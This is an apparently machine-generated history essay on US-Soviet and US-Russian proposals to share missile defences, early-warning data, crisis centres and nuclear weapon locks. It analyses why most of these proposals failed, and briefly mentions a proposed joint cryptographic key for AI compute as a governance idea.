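# Cold War proposals for rivals to share or jointly staff sensitive strategic systems

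## What rivals proposed to share during and after the Cold War

During the Cold War and for some years after it, the United States and the Soviet Union (from the end of 1991, Russia) considered sharing some of their most sensitive systems, including missile defences, locks for nuclear weapons, crisis centres, and data from the satellites and radars that warn of an attack. Much of this was meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war, which leaders on both sides feared with good reason. Yet most of the plans to run a safeguard together failed. Moscow refused some offers outright, and the two governments cut others down until little joint work remained. Two presidents signed an agreement for a missile warning centre in Moscow, but the centre never operated. A few narrow arrangements did work, mostly ones for sending messages.

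Two states feared the same accident but found it very hard to guard against it together, and the reason is not obvious. Understanding what they feared requires a little knowledge of how warning and command worked.

### Warning, command and retaliation

An early warning system uses satellites and radars to detect missile launches and report them to national commanders. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, officers can check one against the other. They must do so quickly because a missile from Soviet territory would land in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could land sooner.

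The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also detected other sources of heat in the air and on the ground. Duty officers at four command posts held conference calls to distinguish these from launches. In the eighteen months to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or nearly two of the latter a week. Four times in 1979 and 1980 they moved to the next level of conference, which included more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the highest level, which included the president.

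One of those four occasions came in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based long-range missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the sensors had reported nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different figures. Within minutes the officers concluded that the data were false. A faulty chip in a communications device had been putting a 2 where there should have been a zero.

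Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had come nowhere near war, because people had caught the machine's mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought the same fault during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have pushed officers who were already on edge much further. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) presents his view alongside the declassified documents. Both judgments can be right, because the safeguard worked in June 1980 on a night when nothing else was going wrong.

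A false alarm on one side also endangered the other. In November 1979 software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live American warning display. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a secret message calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". A senior State Department adviser thought Washington's reply gratuitously insulting. Journalists asked the Pentagon about the risk of a chain reaction, in which Soviet officers would see American forces going on alert, take this for preparation to attack, and put their own forces on alert. An official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

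Waiting until the facts were clear could undermine deterrence. Each side tried to prevent an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer devastating retaliation, which worked only if the victim could still retaliate during or after the attack. American planners therefore wanted the option of launching before most of the incoming warheads landed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, without anyone's agreement, and by some estimates would have less than ten minutes to decide. Soviet planners worried that a first strike might kill their leaders before they could give any order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that allowed a few officers in a bunker to launch the missiles if contact with the leadership had been lost and nuclear weapons were exploding.

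Each government had a selfish interest in the quality of its rival's early-warning system. This became clearer after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1995, Russian operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American nuclear missile. The Cato Institute's *Reducing Common Danger* later argued that Russia no longer had a working fleet of the satellites that had reassured its leaders then, and that helping to restore it would make Americans safer too.

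### Four degrees of sharing

"Sharing" can mean very different things, and a proposal that looks modest under one meaning is close to unthinkable under another, so it helps to separate four degrees of sharing.

In an exchange of information, each side sends the other messages or data and keeps its own systems. Either side can stop sending at any time, and the receiver need not believe what arrives. Technology transfer means giving another state the equipment, designs or know-how to build a system itself, and the giver cannot take back what it has taught. With joint staffing, officers of two rival states work together in one facility, each reporting to their own government. They may see much of each other's methods, but neither takes orders from the other. With a joint key, a system can act only if two or more separate parties each approve, so any one of them can block it by doing nothing.

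These arrangements are only roughly in order, since handing over a design may give away more than years of shared shifts would. The biggest change comes with the joint key, because under the arrangements before it each government can still use its own forces as it likes.

| Date | Proposal | Degree of sharing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan: the United States offers to put atomic energy under an international authority | Technology transfer, in stages, to an international body | The Soviet Union refused |
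| 1955 | Open Skies: each side may fly over the other's territory | Information | The Soviet Union refused |
| 1958–63 | Thor missiles in Britain | Joint key, between allies | Operated from 1959 to 1963 |
| 1962 | American officials let Moscow know about coded locks for nuclear weapons | Information about a technology | Washington explained the idea and kept the designs |
| 1963 | Hot line between Washington and Moscow | Information | Worked |
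| 1971 | Agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war | Information | Signed; the two governments still relied on it in 2000 |
| Early 1980s | Crisis centre with American and Soviet officers side by side | Joint staffing | Cut down to the separate centres of 1987 |
| 1985–86 | Reagan offers to share missile defences | Technology transfer | The Soviet Union refused |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital | Information | Worked |
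| 1999–2000 | Temporary centre for the year 2000 date change | Joint staffing and information | Worked, then closed as planned |
| 2000–10 | Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow | Joint staffing and information | Signed, never opened; first ten-year term ended in June 2010 |

Open Skies failed the fastest. President Eisenhower proposed it at Geneva on 21 July 1955, and the Soviet government definitively rejected it on 4 August (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*).

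The last two rows date from after the Cold War. The temporary centre was a response to fears that computers with two-digit dates would fail on 1 January 2000. John Hamre, the US deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that Russian warning screens might go blank, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999), and the plan was to supply Russia with American launch data if they did. The Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) was to build on that experience. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the idea in September 1998, and Clinton and Putin signed the agreement in June 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Soviet Union had dissolved more than eight years earlier, so Cold War hostility alone can hardly explain why JDEC never opened.

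### No veto between rivals

None of the US-Soviet and US-Russian safety proposals between 1962 and 2000 would have given either side a veto over the other's weapons. A hot line carries messages that the other side can ignore. A state that copies its rival's coded lock still chooses its own codes. Officers in a joint crisis centre could have warned, explained and argued, but each government would have kept command of its forces. Reagan's offer to share missile defences is the least clear case, because working defences would have made the other side's missiles less effective. But they would have acted only after launch and given their owner no say in whether the other side launched.

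The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) sets out the terms for the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in full. An American and a Russian head were to manage the centre with equal rights, and crews from both countries were to share the shifts. For each ballistic missile launch that their national systems detected, the two sides would exchange the time, the general class of missile, the launch location, the direction, and where and when the missile was expected to land. Neither had to reveal which satellite or radar had detected it. Changes to how the centre worked required agreement in a joint commission, so either government could block them. The memorandum gave neither government any power over the other's missiles.

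Nobody went further, because giving a rival a veto over retaliation would have undermined deterrence. If the United States had needed a Soviet key to launch its missiles, Soviet leaders could have attacked knowing that they could prevent retaliation by withholding the key. An American key to Soviet missiles would have weakened Soviet deterrence in the same way.

This makes the failures more puzzling, though. The plans that Moscow refused, or that the two governments trimmed or abandoned, did not require anyone to give up the power to retaliate, so something else must have stopped them.

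### Joint keys between friends

During the Cold War, the United States shared joint keys with its allies. The clearest case is Thor, a missile with a range of 1,500 miles that could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own and operate the missiles, the United States would keep ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads, and any launch would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, promised the House of Commons that this meant a "joint positive decision" by governments, not military commanders (Hansard, 1958).

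The British government had political reasons to want this. The Labour opposition was attacking it for having too little knowledge or control of American nuclear operations on British soil. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) uses archival records to show that British negotiators asked during the talks for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

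A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The British officer took orders from the Air Ministry and the American from Strategic Air Command, so each government had a physical veto over all 60 missiles. The governments also needed a procedure for the prime minister and the president to reach a joint decision quickly. The two leaders settled one in the Murphy-Dean agreement of June 1958. *A matter of joint decision* traces the agreement's history.

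The dual-key equipment worked less reliably than the treaty implied. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer remembered that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently in a constructive spirit. The two vetoes were also unequal. Twigge and Scott think it just possible that British crews could have armed their missiles without American consent, but virtually inconceivable that the lone American in the launch procedure could have overridden the British.

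Readiness also conflicted with control. The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have required 24 to 57 hours of preparation before a launch. British intelligence expected about 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack. In May 1960 it was decided to keep the warheads fitted instead, which meant a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. But American law required American custody of the warheads, and the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was warned that if holding one of two keys counted as exclusive custody, the British could claim it too.

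Thor became operational in June 1959, and the last missiles left their sites in August 1963. The joint key worked for those four years, in that both governments accepted it and no missile was launched. It helped that both key-holders expected to fight the same enemy, so neither had much reason to fear that the other would refuse to launch. If one did refuse, only 60 missiles would have gone unused, and each country also had its own bombers.

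Washington still worried about weapons in allied hands. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority, for the weapons in NATO commands. A memorandum attached to the order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), listed protection against unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" among the possible aims. The Thors never received these locks. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy and his advisers worried about the similar Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which someone there might fire without permission.

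### A key to AI, and four explanations

A joint AI key would apply this kind of control to AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A large training run could start only after every required party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites PALs as a precedent for this arrangement. No prototype exists, and Ansari (2026) rates the idea as speculative in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

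Thor is a poor precedent for rival powers holding the keys together, and the US-Soviet record contains no example of it. That record does suggest four competing explanations for why even weaker forms of sharing broke down. The first is that nobody could believe a promise to share later, because the side with the finished system would by then have little reason to keep its word. The second is that sharing a safeguard exposes secrets, such as how one's own weapons might be disabled. The third is that joint staffing was unnecessary, since two separate centres with a good line between them could do the same job. The fourth is legal and political neglect, which at least one reported fact supports. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reported that the unresolved issues in the stalled JDEC project included who would pay for what and who would be liable for damage.

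## Why promises to share later were not believed

In the largest American offers, the United States would share only after the Soviet Union had given up weapons or secrecy of its own. The argument that Moscow could not rely on such promises is strong because a Soviet leader could have good reason to refuse even if he believed the American president was sincere.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. Under his plan an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could endanger other countries, such as making the material for bombs. It would license and inspect all other atomic work, and do its own advanced research so that its staff would recognise misuse.

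The problem was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its full knowledge of atomic production only when a control system, including punishments for violators, was working. Governments would negotiate the stages later, but inspectors would need to find the world's uranium before they could control it. The Soviet Union would therefore have opened a closed country to foreigners while the Americans still had their bombs. In July, while the commission was still discussing the plan, the United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

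Baruch also wanted to limit the veto, which let each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block action against itself. He argued that a state that broke the atomic rules must not be able to veto its own punishment. To Moscow this looked like a trap, because the United States and its friends had a reliable majority at the United Nations. Without a veto, mostly American allies would judge the Soviet Union in any dispute.

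Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Like the American plan, this required the other side to take the risk first. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have disarmed before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs.

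On 30 December the commission approved a report along Baruch's lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan may not have been why Stalin refused it. He had made his atomic project urgent in August 1945, straight after Hiroshima, and may have wanted a bomb on any terms. We can't infer his motive from the refusal alone, because either motive would have led him to refuse. But the order of steps in Gromyko's plan posed the same problem for the Americans, and it clearly mattered to them.

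### How much confidence a promise needs

A deal can fail because one side cannot assure the other that it will keep its promise once circumstances change, which is called a commitment problem. A calculation with invented numbers shows why even a fairly believable promise may not be enough.

Suppose a strong state promises to share a missile defence with a weaker one after both have destroyed their missiles. If the strong state keeps its promise, the weaker one gains 10. If the strong state breaks it, the weaker one loses 40, because it now has neither missiles nor a defence and its rival has a shield. Refusing the deal leaves everything as it was, which counts as zero. If p is the probability that the strong state will keep its word, accepting is worth on average

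10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40.

Accepting has a positive expected value only if the weaker state is more than 80% confident that the promise will be kept (p > 0.8). A government that put the chance at 70% would be right to refuse even though it thought the promise was probably good, because accepting would be worth −5.

The strong state might, for example, value the removal of its rival's missiles at 20 and count handing over the defence as a loss of 15. The bargain would leave it 5 better off, so it can sincerely want the deal and intend to keep it. But once the missiles are gone, it already has the 20, and keeping its promise would only bring the loss of 15. It then does better by breaking the promise, unless doing so would lose it more than 15 in some other way. The weaker state can foresee this before it signs.

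The weaker state would accept more readily if a broken promise could do it less harm. If it could lose only 10, it would need just over 50% confidence that the promise would be kept. It would also accept more readily if refusing left it worse off. Suppose the strong state will build its defence anyway, and the weaker state would lose 20 by facing that defence without a deal. Accepting then makes sense whenever 50p − 40 is greater than −20, which requires just over 40% confidence. This explanation therefore depends a good deal on how much the Soviet leaders feared an American defence.

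### Reagan's offer before Reykjavik

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, on 23 March 1983. Within a week he told reporters that a future president could offer the finished defence to the Soviet Union. He repeated the idea in a televised debate in October 1984. His Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, said he sharply disagreed with giving the Soviet Union such advanced technology. A Soviet viewer could reasonably have wondered whether a different president would keep Reagan's promise.

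Reagan wanted to calm the Soviet fear that SDI would let the United States strike first without facing retaliation. If a first strike destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, even an early version of SDI might stop the few that survived, although nobody expected it to stop thousands arriving at once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had addressed this danger by limiting each country to a small number of interceptors, by then at one site.

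As Reagan's advisers prepared for a summit that one of them expected to be largely about SDI, Reagan told them that the United States must promise to share a working defence with the world, according to the State Department's *Notes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. He made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, at Geneva in November 1985. Gorbachev was not persuaded, even though Reagan also proposed "open laboratories", under which experts from each side could visit the other's research on defences.

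The following June, Reagan explained his thinking to his senior officials at two meetings. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, recorded the first in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. Reagan wanted to invite Soviet observers to American tests and to make deployment depend on eliminating all nuclear weapons. Once the Americans knew the defence worked, they would make it available to the Soviet Union and everyone else to protect against any third country that built missiles.

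At the second meeting, on 12 June, Reagan said that the United States did not want to be able to strike first, but that the Soviets probably wouldn't believe it. James Baker, the treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would agree to share before the two sides gave up their ballistic missiles. The minutes, in the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986), contain no direct answer. Reagan said that the two governments would have to negotiate when to deploy and how deployment would be linked to eliminating missiles. Under the written guidance that followed, either side would share its system after both had witnessed tests proving that it worked.

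Reagan proposed a version of this to Gorbachev in a letter of 25 July. Until the end of 1991, both sides would keep to the research and testing that the ABM Treaty allowed. After that, a government that wanted to deploy defences would first have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks brought no agreement, it could deploy on six months' notice. The proposal would have made offering a plan a binding duty, but a later administration could have offered one, let the talks fail, and deployed defences alone without breaking the agreement.

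### Reykjavik

The two leaders met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that on the first afternoon Reagan offered to sign a treaty at once committing the United States to share the benefits of defence "in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles". He also reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to put nuclear weapons under international control when it was the only country that had them. "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't," he said. Reagan was using the Baruch Plan as evidence of good faith, but Gorbachev moved on to his next question.

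Gorbachev responded to Reagan's offer to share at the very end of the session. He said he was sorry, but he could not take the president seriously. The United States would not give the Soviets "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories", he said. He compared sharing advanced technology to a second American Revolution and ruled it out. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

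Gorbachev was judging a promise about the future by present behaviour, and Washington did restrict sales of oil equipment and advanced machinery to the Soviet Union. A government that withholds drills seems unlikely to hand over space weapons. That inference isn't certain, because the Americans could have obtained the end of Soviet missiles in return for sharing a defence, but not for selling drills. Under the order Reagan preferred, however, those missiles would already have been gone by the time the defence was ready to share, so the Americans would no longer have had that incentive.

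In a broadcast on 13 October 1986, Reagan said that sharing would come last (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev*, 1986). A treaty would come first, followed by tests with Soviet observers. If the defence proved practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles, "and then we would share the benefits of advanced defenses".

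However, the talks broke down over whether to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory, not over sharing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit records that Gorbachev, in his opening proposals on the first morning, asked both sides to accept that limit and keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years. By the last afternoon the leaders were close on almost everything else. They would halve their long-range nuclear forces in five years and eliminate all ballistic missiles in the next five. Reagan suggested eliminating all nuclear weapons in that second period, and Gorbachev seemed willing to accept. Reagan also accepted the ten-year commitment to the treaty, but he would not accept the word "laboratory".

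Reagan wanted the treaty text to permit whatever "research, development and testing" the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two governments disagreed about what that covered. Gorbachev asked whether Reagan had left out the laboratories deliberately, and Reagan said he had. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Gorbachev then said he feared that if he let the United States test SDI in space while both sides were eliminating missiles, it would be ready to deploy by the end of the ten years, and people in Moscow would call him "a fool and irresponsible leader". Reagan said that giving in would hurt him badly at home and asked for the concession as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he could sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Neither gave way, and the talks ended without an agreement.

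The promise to share barely came up in this last argument. In the American record, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), Reagan says in one sentence that the Americans would make the defence available to the Soviet side if it wanted it. The final American draft, which he read aloud, did not include that promise. It provided only that either side could deploy defences after ten years unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

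The commitment problem helps to explain why Gorbachev cared so much about laboratories. He could not make a future American government share, but he could try to keep it from having a finished defence when the last missile was gone. In the invented example, he was trying to reduce the loss of 40. He also said in that session that an agreement with a winner and a loser would not last, because the loser would take steps to undermine it once it was in force.

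Reagan replied that a defence against missiles would threaten nobody once the missiles were gone. A Soviet commentator, translated in a collection from the US defence department's technical archive (DTIC), answered that month that the danger lay in the years of transition, because the fewer missiles each side had left, the more a sudden breakthrough in defence could upset the balance. The commentator also thought that SDI weapons could destroy the satellites on which missile warning depended, and that the research might lead to new offensive weapons. In the commentator's view, American assurances could not settle the matter, because intentions were "a purely subjective and changeable matter" and only capabilities counted.

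This commentary illustrates the commitment problem, but it also contains reasons to oppose SDI that are unrelated to it. For instance, if space weapons could blind warning satellites, a Soviet government might have wanted to stop them even if the promise to share were perfectly reliable, because sharing would have left both countries able to blind each other.

It is also hard to know how much Gorbachev feared SDI. He told Reagan on the first day that it was not a military concern, because the Soviet Union would answer it with a different and, he implied, cheaper response. If he meant this, he had little to lose by refusing the deal and would have needed strong confidence in American promises to accept it. On the second day, though, he said that testing in space would damage the security of one side, and he gave up a sweeping disarmament agreement to prevent it. Pavel Palazhchenko, his interpreter,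 later recalled that many on the Soviet side thought SDI could not be stopped but hoped to restrain it. People who held that view would have felt more pressure to accept a deal.

### What American officials said in private

The minutes of Reagan's meetings, which Soviet leaders could not read, largely support their doubts. The minutes show that Reagan was committed to sharing, but that his officials were trying to work out what he could mean by it.

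In December 1985, the White House science adviser, George "Jay" Keyworth, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control space-based defences. A group from several departments studied the idea and had rejected it by July 1986. Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, told him in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that Keyworth's scheme might let the Soviet Union secretly disable the defence or learn enough to build countermeasures. Poindexter promised to keep looking at ways to share control.

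His memorandum also listed conditions for any sharing plan. The plan had to protect intelligence sources, leave the defence invulnerable to countermeasures, and cost no more than it was worth to the United States. It also had to show credibly that the Americans were not seeking superiority, and to comply with American policy on technology transfer. Under that policy, Washington was refusing to sell the Soviet Union much less sensitive equipment, so the last condition supported Gorbachev's remark about drills and milk factories more than he could have known.

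Around June 1986, more than three years after Reagan first spoke of sharing, the National Security Council staff still had on their list of tasks to "figure out a way to share the benefits of strategic defense with the Soviets". The list, which appears in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, also included protecting SDI's funding in Congress and making sure the programme outlived the administration.

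The promise narrowed as officials filled in the details. In June 1986 Reagan's guidance was that either side would share "its ABM system" with the other. In October, according to the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya*, Admiral Poindexter told foreign journalists that the president was not offering the Soviet Union technical documentation on SDI. *Izvestiya* was a hostile source and presented this as a correction of Reagan, but George Shultz, the secretary of state, later said much the same in private. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* of 10 February 1987 record him reminding his colleagues that the offer was "to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology". In his view, the elimination of ballistic missiles was itself the shared benefit, which would have left the United States with nothing to hand over.

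Weinberger said at the same meeting that the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some". He favoured a promise not to deploy before 1991, five years less than Reagan had offered in Iceland. He saw no problem in going back on the longer offer, because the Soviets had not accepted it. "The situation has changed," he said. "We have had much more technical progress since then." Withdrawing a rejected offer did not break a promise, but only four months after Iceland, Weinberger was already citing technical progress as a reason to offer less.

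Reagan had a new idea, an international defence that a group from several countries could monitor. Weinberger asked whether the United States would go ahead without Soviet agreement or wait for it. "Hell no! We would press forward," Reagan said, apparently meaning that the United States would not wait. Paul Nitze, an experienced arms negotiator, predicted that the Soviets would try to fill the group with people they could influence.

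### Sincerity was not enough

Private records strongly suggest that Reagan meant his offer to share, though some historians and many contemporaries have taken it for a public relations device. He said the same things to his cabinet as to Gorbachev and the public, and he kept returning to them when his officials plainly wanted to change the subject. Giving away the shield made sense if he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and a writer in War on the Rocks who had doubted that he did describes being persuaded by twenty years of studying the records.

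But Reagan would not have been the one to share SDI. He was due to leave office in January 1989, and Poindexter said at the June meetings that the president's vision of SDI could not be achieved by then. Shultz thought a decision to deploy was five or six years off. Reagan himself said at Reykjavik that the danger the defence would guard against lay "in someone else's time", and that the leaders of that time might find it too expensive to deploy at all. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the June meetings shows Shultz worrying about how to commit later administrations to SDI. If American officials were not sure that Reagan's successors would continue the programme, Gorbachev could hardly be sure that they would share it.

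Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Gorbachev was 95% sure Reagan was sincere and thought there was a 75% chance that a later president and Congress would honour a sincere promise. He would then have put the chance of the promise being kept at about 71%, short of the 80% he would have needed. Even if he had been certain of Reagan's sincerity, the chance would have been only 75%.

The Americans reasoned about Soviet promises in the same way. After Reykjavik, Reagan told the country that SDI was an "insurance policy" in case Moscow did not keep its commitments. The next day he told reporters that it protected the United States against the possibility that the Soviets "may change their minds" before all the missiles were gone (Reagan Library, 1986). This was prudent, but it was strange to also ask the Soviet Union to trust an American promise for ten years without any insurance of its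 own.

### Treaties, open laboratories and joint development

A treaty was the obvious way to make the promise to share believable, and Reagan offered one. It would have made the promise harder to break, since an American president who refused to share would have been violating American law. But the treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and would have had to define "benefits", a term on which Reagan's own officials did not agree.

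The ABM Treaty was also a discouraging precedent. By 1986 the Reagan administration was arguing that the treaty allowed more testing than earlier administrations had thought, and at the February 1987 meeting Weinberger wanted to act on this reading. The Americans also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Because the two governments could not agree on what the 1972 treaty meant, they were unlikely to put much weight on a new one about a technology that did not exist yet.

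Open laboratories would have let Soviet visitors check whether the Americans were working on lasers to burn cities, as some in Moscow feared, and observers at tests could have seen how well the defence performed. But neither would have shown them what a president would decide to do with the technology in 1996.

Joint development would have solved the commitment problem. If Soviet and American engineers had built the defence together, both countries would have acquired the knowledge as they worked, and neither would have had to rely on a promise to share it later. But joint development was unacceptable because of the fear of exposing designs, which had already defeated Keyworth's proposal for joint control. Schemes that gave Moscow more protection against a broken promise would also have had to reveal more about the American defence.

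Gorbachev's own solution was to slow the Americans down. This would have required less of Washington than joint development, since he would have allowed ten years of laboratory research. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, recalled in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that most of the advisers thought the president could accept this limit. Rowny and others advised against it, and Reagan agreed with them that it would kill SDI.

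The two sides still distrusted each other the next year, but the agreement they reached then required much less trust. *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported Gorbachev's statement after the summit that his concessions would remain on offer, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles. The two leaders signed that treaty in December. Both sides destroyed their missiles over the same three years, with inspectors from the other side watching. Neither had to finish before the other began, or believe a promise about a technology that had yet to be developed.

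### Later offers

After the Cold War, Moscow made offers as well. In January 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed to the UN Security Council a global defence system that would combine SDI work with Russian technology. That June he and President George H. W. Bush agreed to explore a joint system against limited missile attacks, and officials from the two countries began to meet. After Bush lost the election, the Clinton administration had other priorities and let the project lapse in 1993.

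In the 1992 case, the weaker side had proposed the sharing and was not being asked to disarm first and wait, so the original commitment problem was largely absent. The plan ended with a change of government in Washington, seven months after two presidents had endorsed it. Gorbachev would have run the same risk by relying on Reagan's promise. But the plan's end also looks a lot like ordinary political neglect, and the 1992 case is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

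In 2007 Vladimir Putin proposed sharing at the outset, rather than promising it for later. The United States wanted to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against missiles from Iran. In June Putin offered to share data from a radar that Russia already operated at Gabala in Azerbaijan if Washington cancelled its plans. A month later he added joint use of a radar under construction at Armavir in southern Russia. According to a chronology in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), experts met ten times over the next year. American officials offered Russia technical monitoring of the Polish and Czech sites, liaison officers and shared warning data, including through the data centre in Moscow that the two governments had agreed on in 2000.

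Russia was offering something that already existed, so the Americans did not have to wait for it, but an American defence of Europe that depended on Russian radars would have worked only as long as Russia kept sending the data. If Russia stopped, the alternative sites would no longer have been available. This worry gained some support in December 2012, when Russia stopped using the Gabala radar, which it had only leased, after failing to agree on a new rent with Azerbaijan. Gabala was also designed to detect launches and could not guide interceptors as precisely as the planned Czech radar. The Americans were willing to use it as an addition but not as a replacement.

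Meanwhile, Russia and NATO, the Western military alliance, made progress on a smaller project. Between 2004 and 2008 they held four exercises on defending troops in the field against short-range missiles. The war in Georgia stopped this work in August 2008.

NATO and Russia tried again at Lisbon in November 2010. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, proposed one missile defence for all of Europe, with shared command and a separate sector for each side to protect. A NATO country could then have had to depend on Russian officers to shoot down a missile heading for it. NATO preferred two separate systems linked by centres for exchanging data and planning operations. In March 2012 the two sides practised some of this in a computer exercise in Germany, including ways to coordinate interceptions, but they never agreed on whether either side would depend on the other for its defence.

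Russia also wanted a legally binding guarantee that NATO's interceptors would not threaten its own missiles. At its Chicago summit in May 2012, NATO declared that the defence was not directed against Russia and would not undermine its deterrent. Experts at Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies agreed about the capabilities, concluding that year that the United States had no defence that could stop a Russian retaliatory strike and would not have one in the foreseeable future. But NATO could still build more and faster interceptors after its declaration. This was another commitment problem, although the promise was now to show restraint rather than to share.

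Fear of what NATO might build later does not explain everything about the talks. In March 2013 the United States cancelled the planned interceptor that had worried Russia most, a fast one meant to hit long-range missiles. President Obama also reportedly offered Putin a legally binding agreement to make the two countries' defences transparent to each other. If that fear had been the main obstacle, these steps should have helped. Instead, Putin dissolved his working group on cooperation with NATO that October, and American and Russian officials held their last meeting on the subject in December. Washington could still have revived the interceptor, but if that possibility was enough to prevent a deal, no American concession short of giving up missile defence would have satisfied Russia, and it is doubtful that Russia was waiting for a promise it could believe.

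## Nuclear weapon locks and the fear of giving away secrets

Reagan offered to share a missile defence that nobody had built, so the Soviet Union could judge only his promise. By contrast, the United States was fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), from the early 1960s and could have explained or supplied them at any time. American officials explained the idea to Moscow soon after President Kennedy ordered the locks, but Washington turned down a Chinese request for help with them twenty years later. Because the technology already existed, PALs are a good test of the view that governments refuse to share safeguards for fear of exposing secrets.

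### From combination locks to locks built into the weapon

In late 1960 a group from the US Congress toured NATO bases where allied crews stood ready to use American nuclear weapons. At a German airfield, the visitors asked a young American sentry armed with a carbine what he would do if an allied pilot tried to take off without permission in an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the group, told him to shoot the bomb.

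After the tour, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recommended electronic devices to improve American control of the weapons. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which Kennedy issued that June, covered weapons for American as well as allied forces. The programme received the highest national priority the following March, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

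The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes permissive action links (PALs) as "coded switches" that supplement the administrative controls on nuclear weapons. Those controls, which include guards, custody rules and orders from above, depend on people behaving as they should, and a PAL is meant to work when they don't. It offers no protection against a leader misled by a false alarm, because the leader's order comes with the right code.

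The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later versions had four, so that two people could each know half of the combination. Electromechanical switches came next. A crew operated them by plugging in a portable device and entering a short code. The early switches were attached to the weapon's electrical circuits, and designers recognised that a skilled person with enough time might bypass them.

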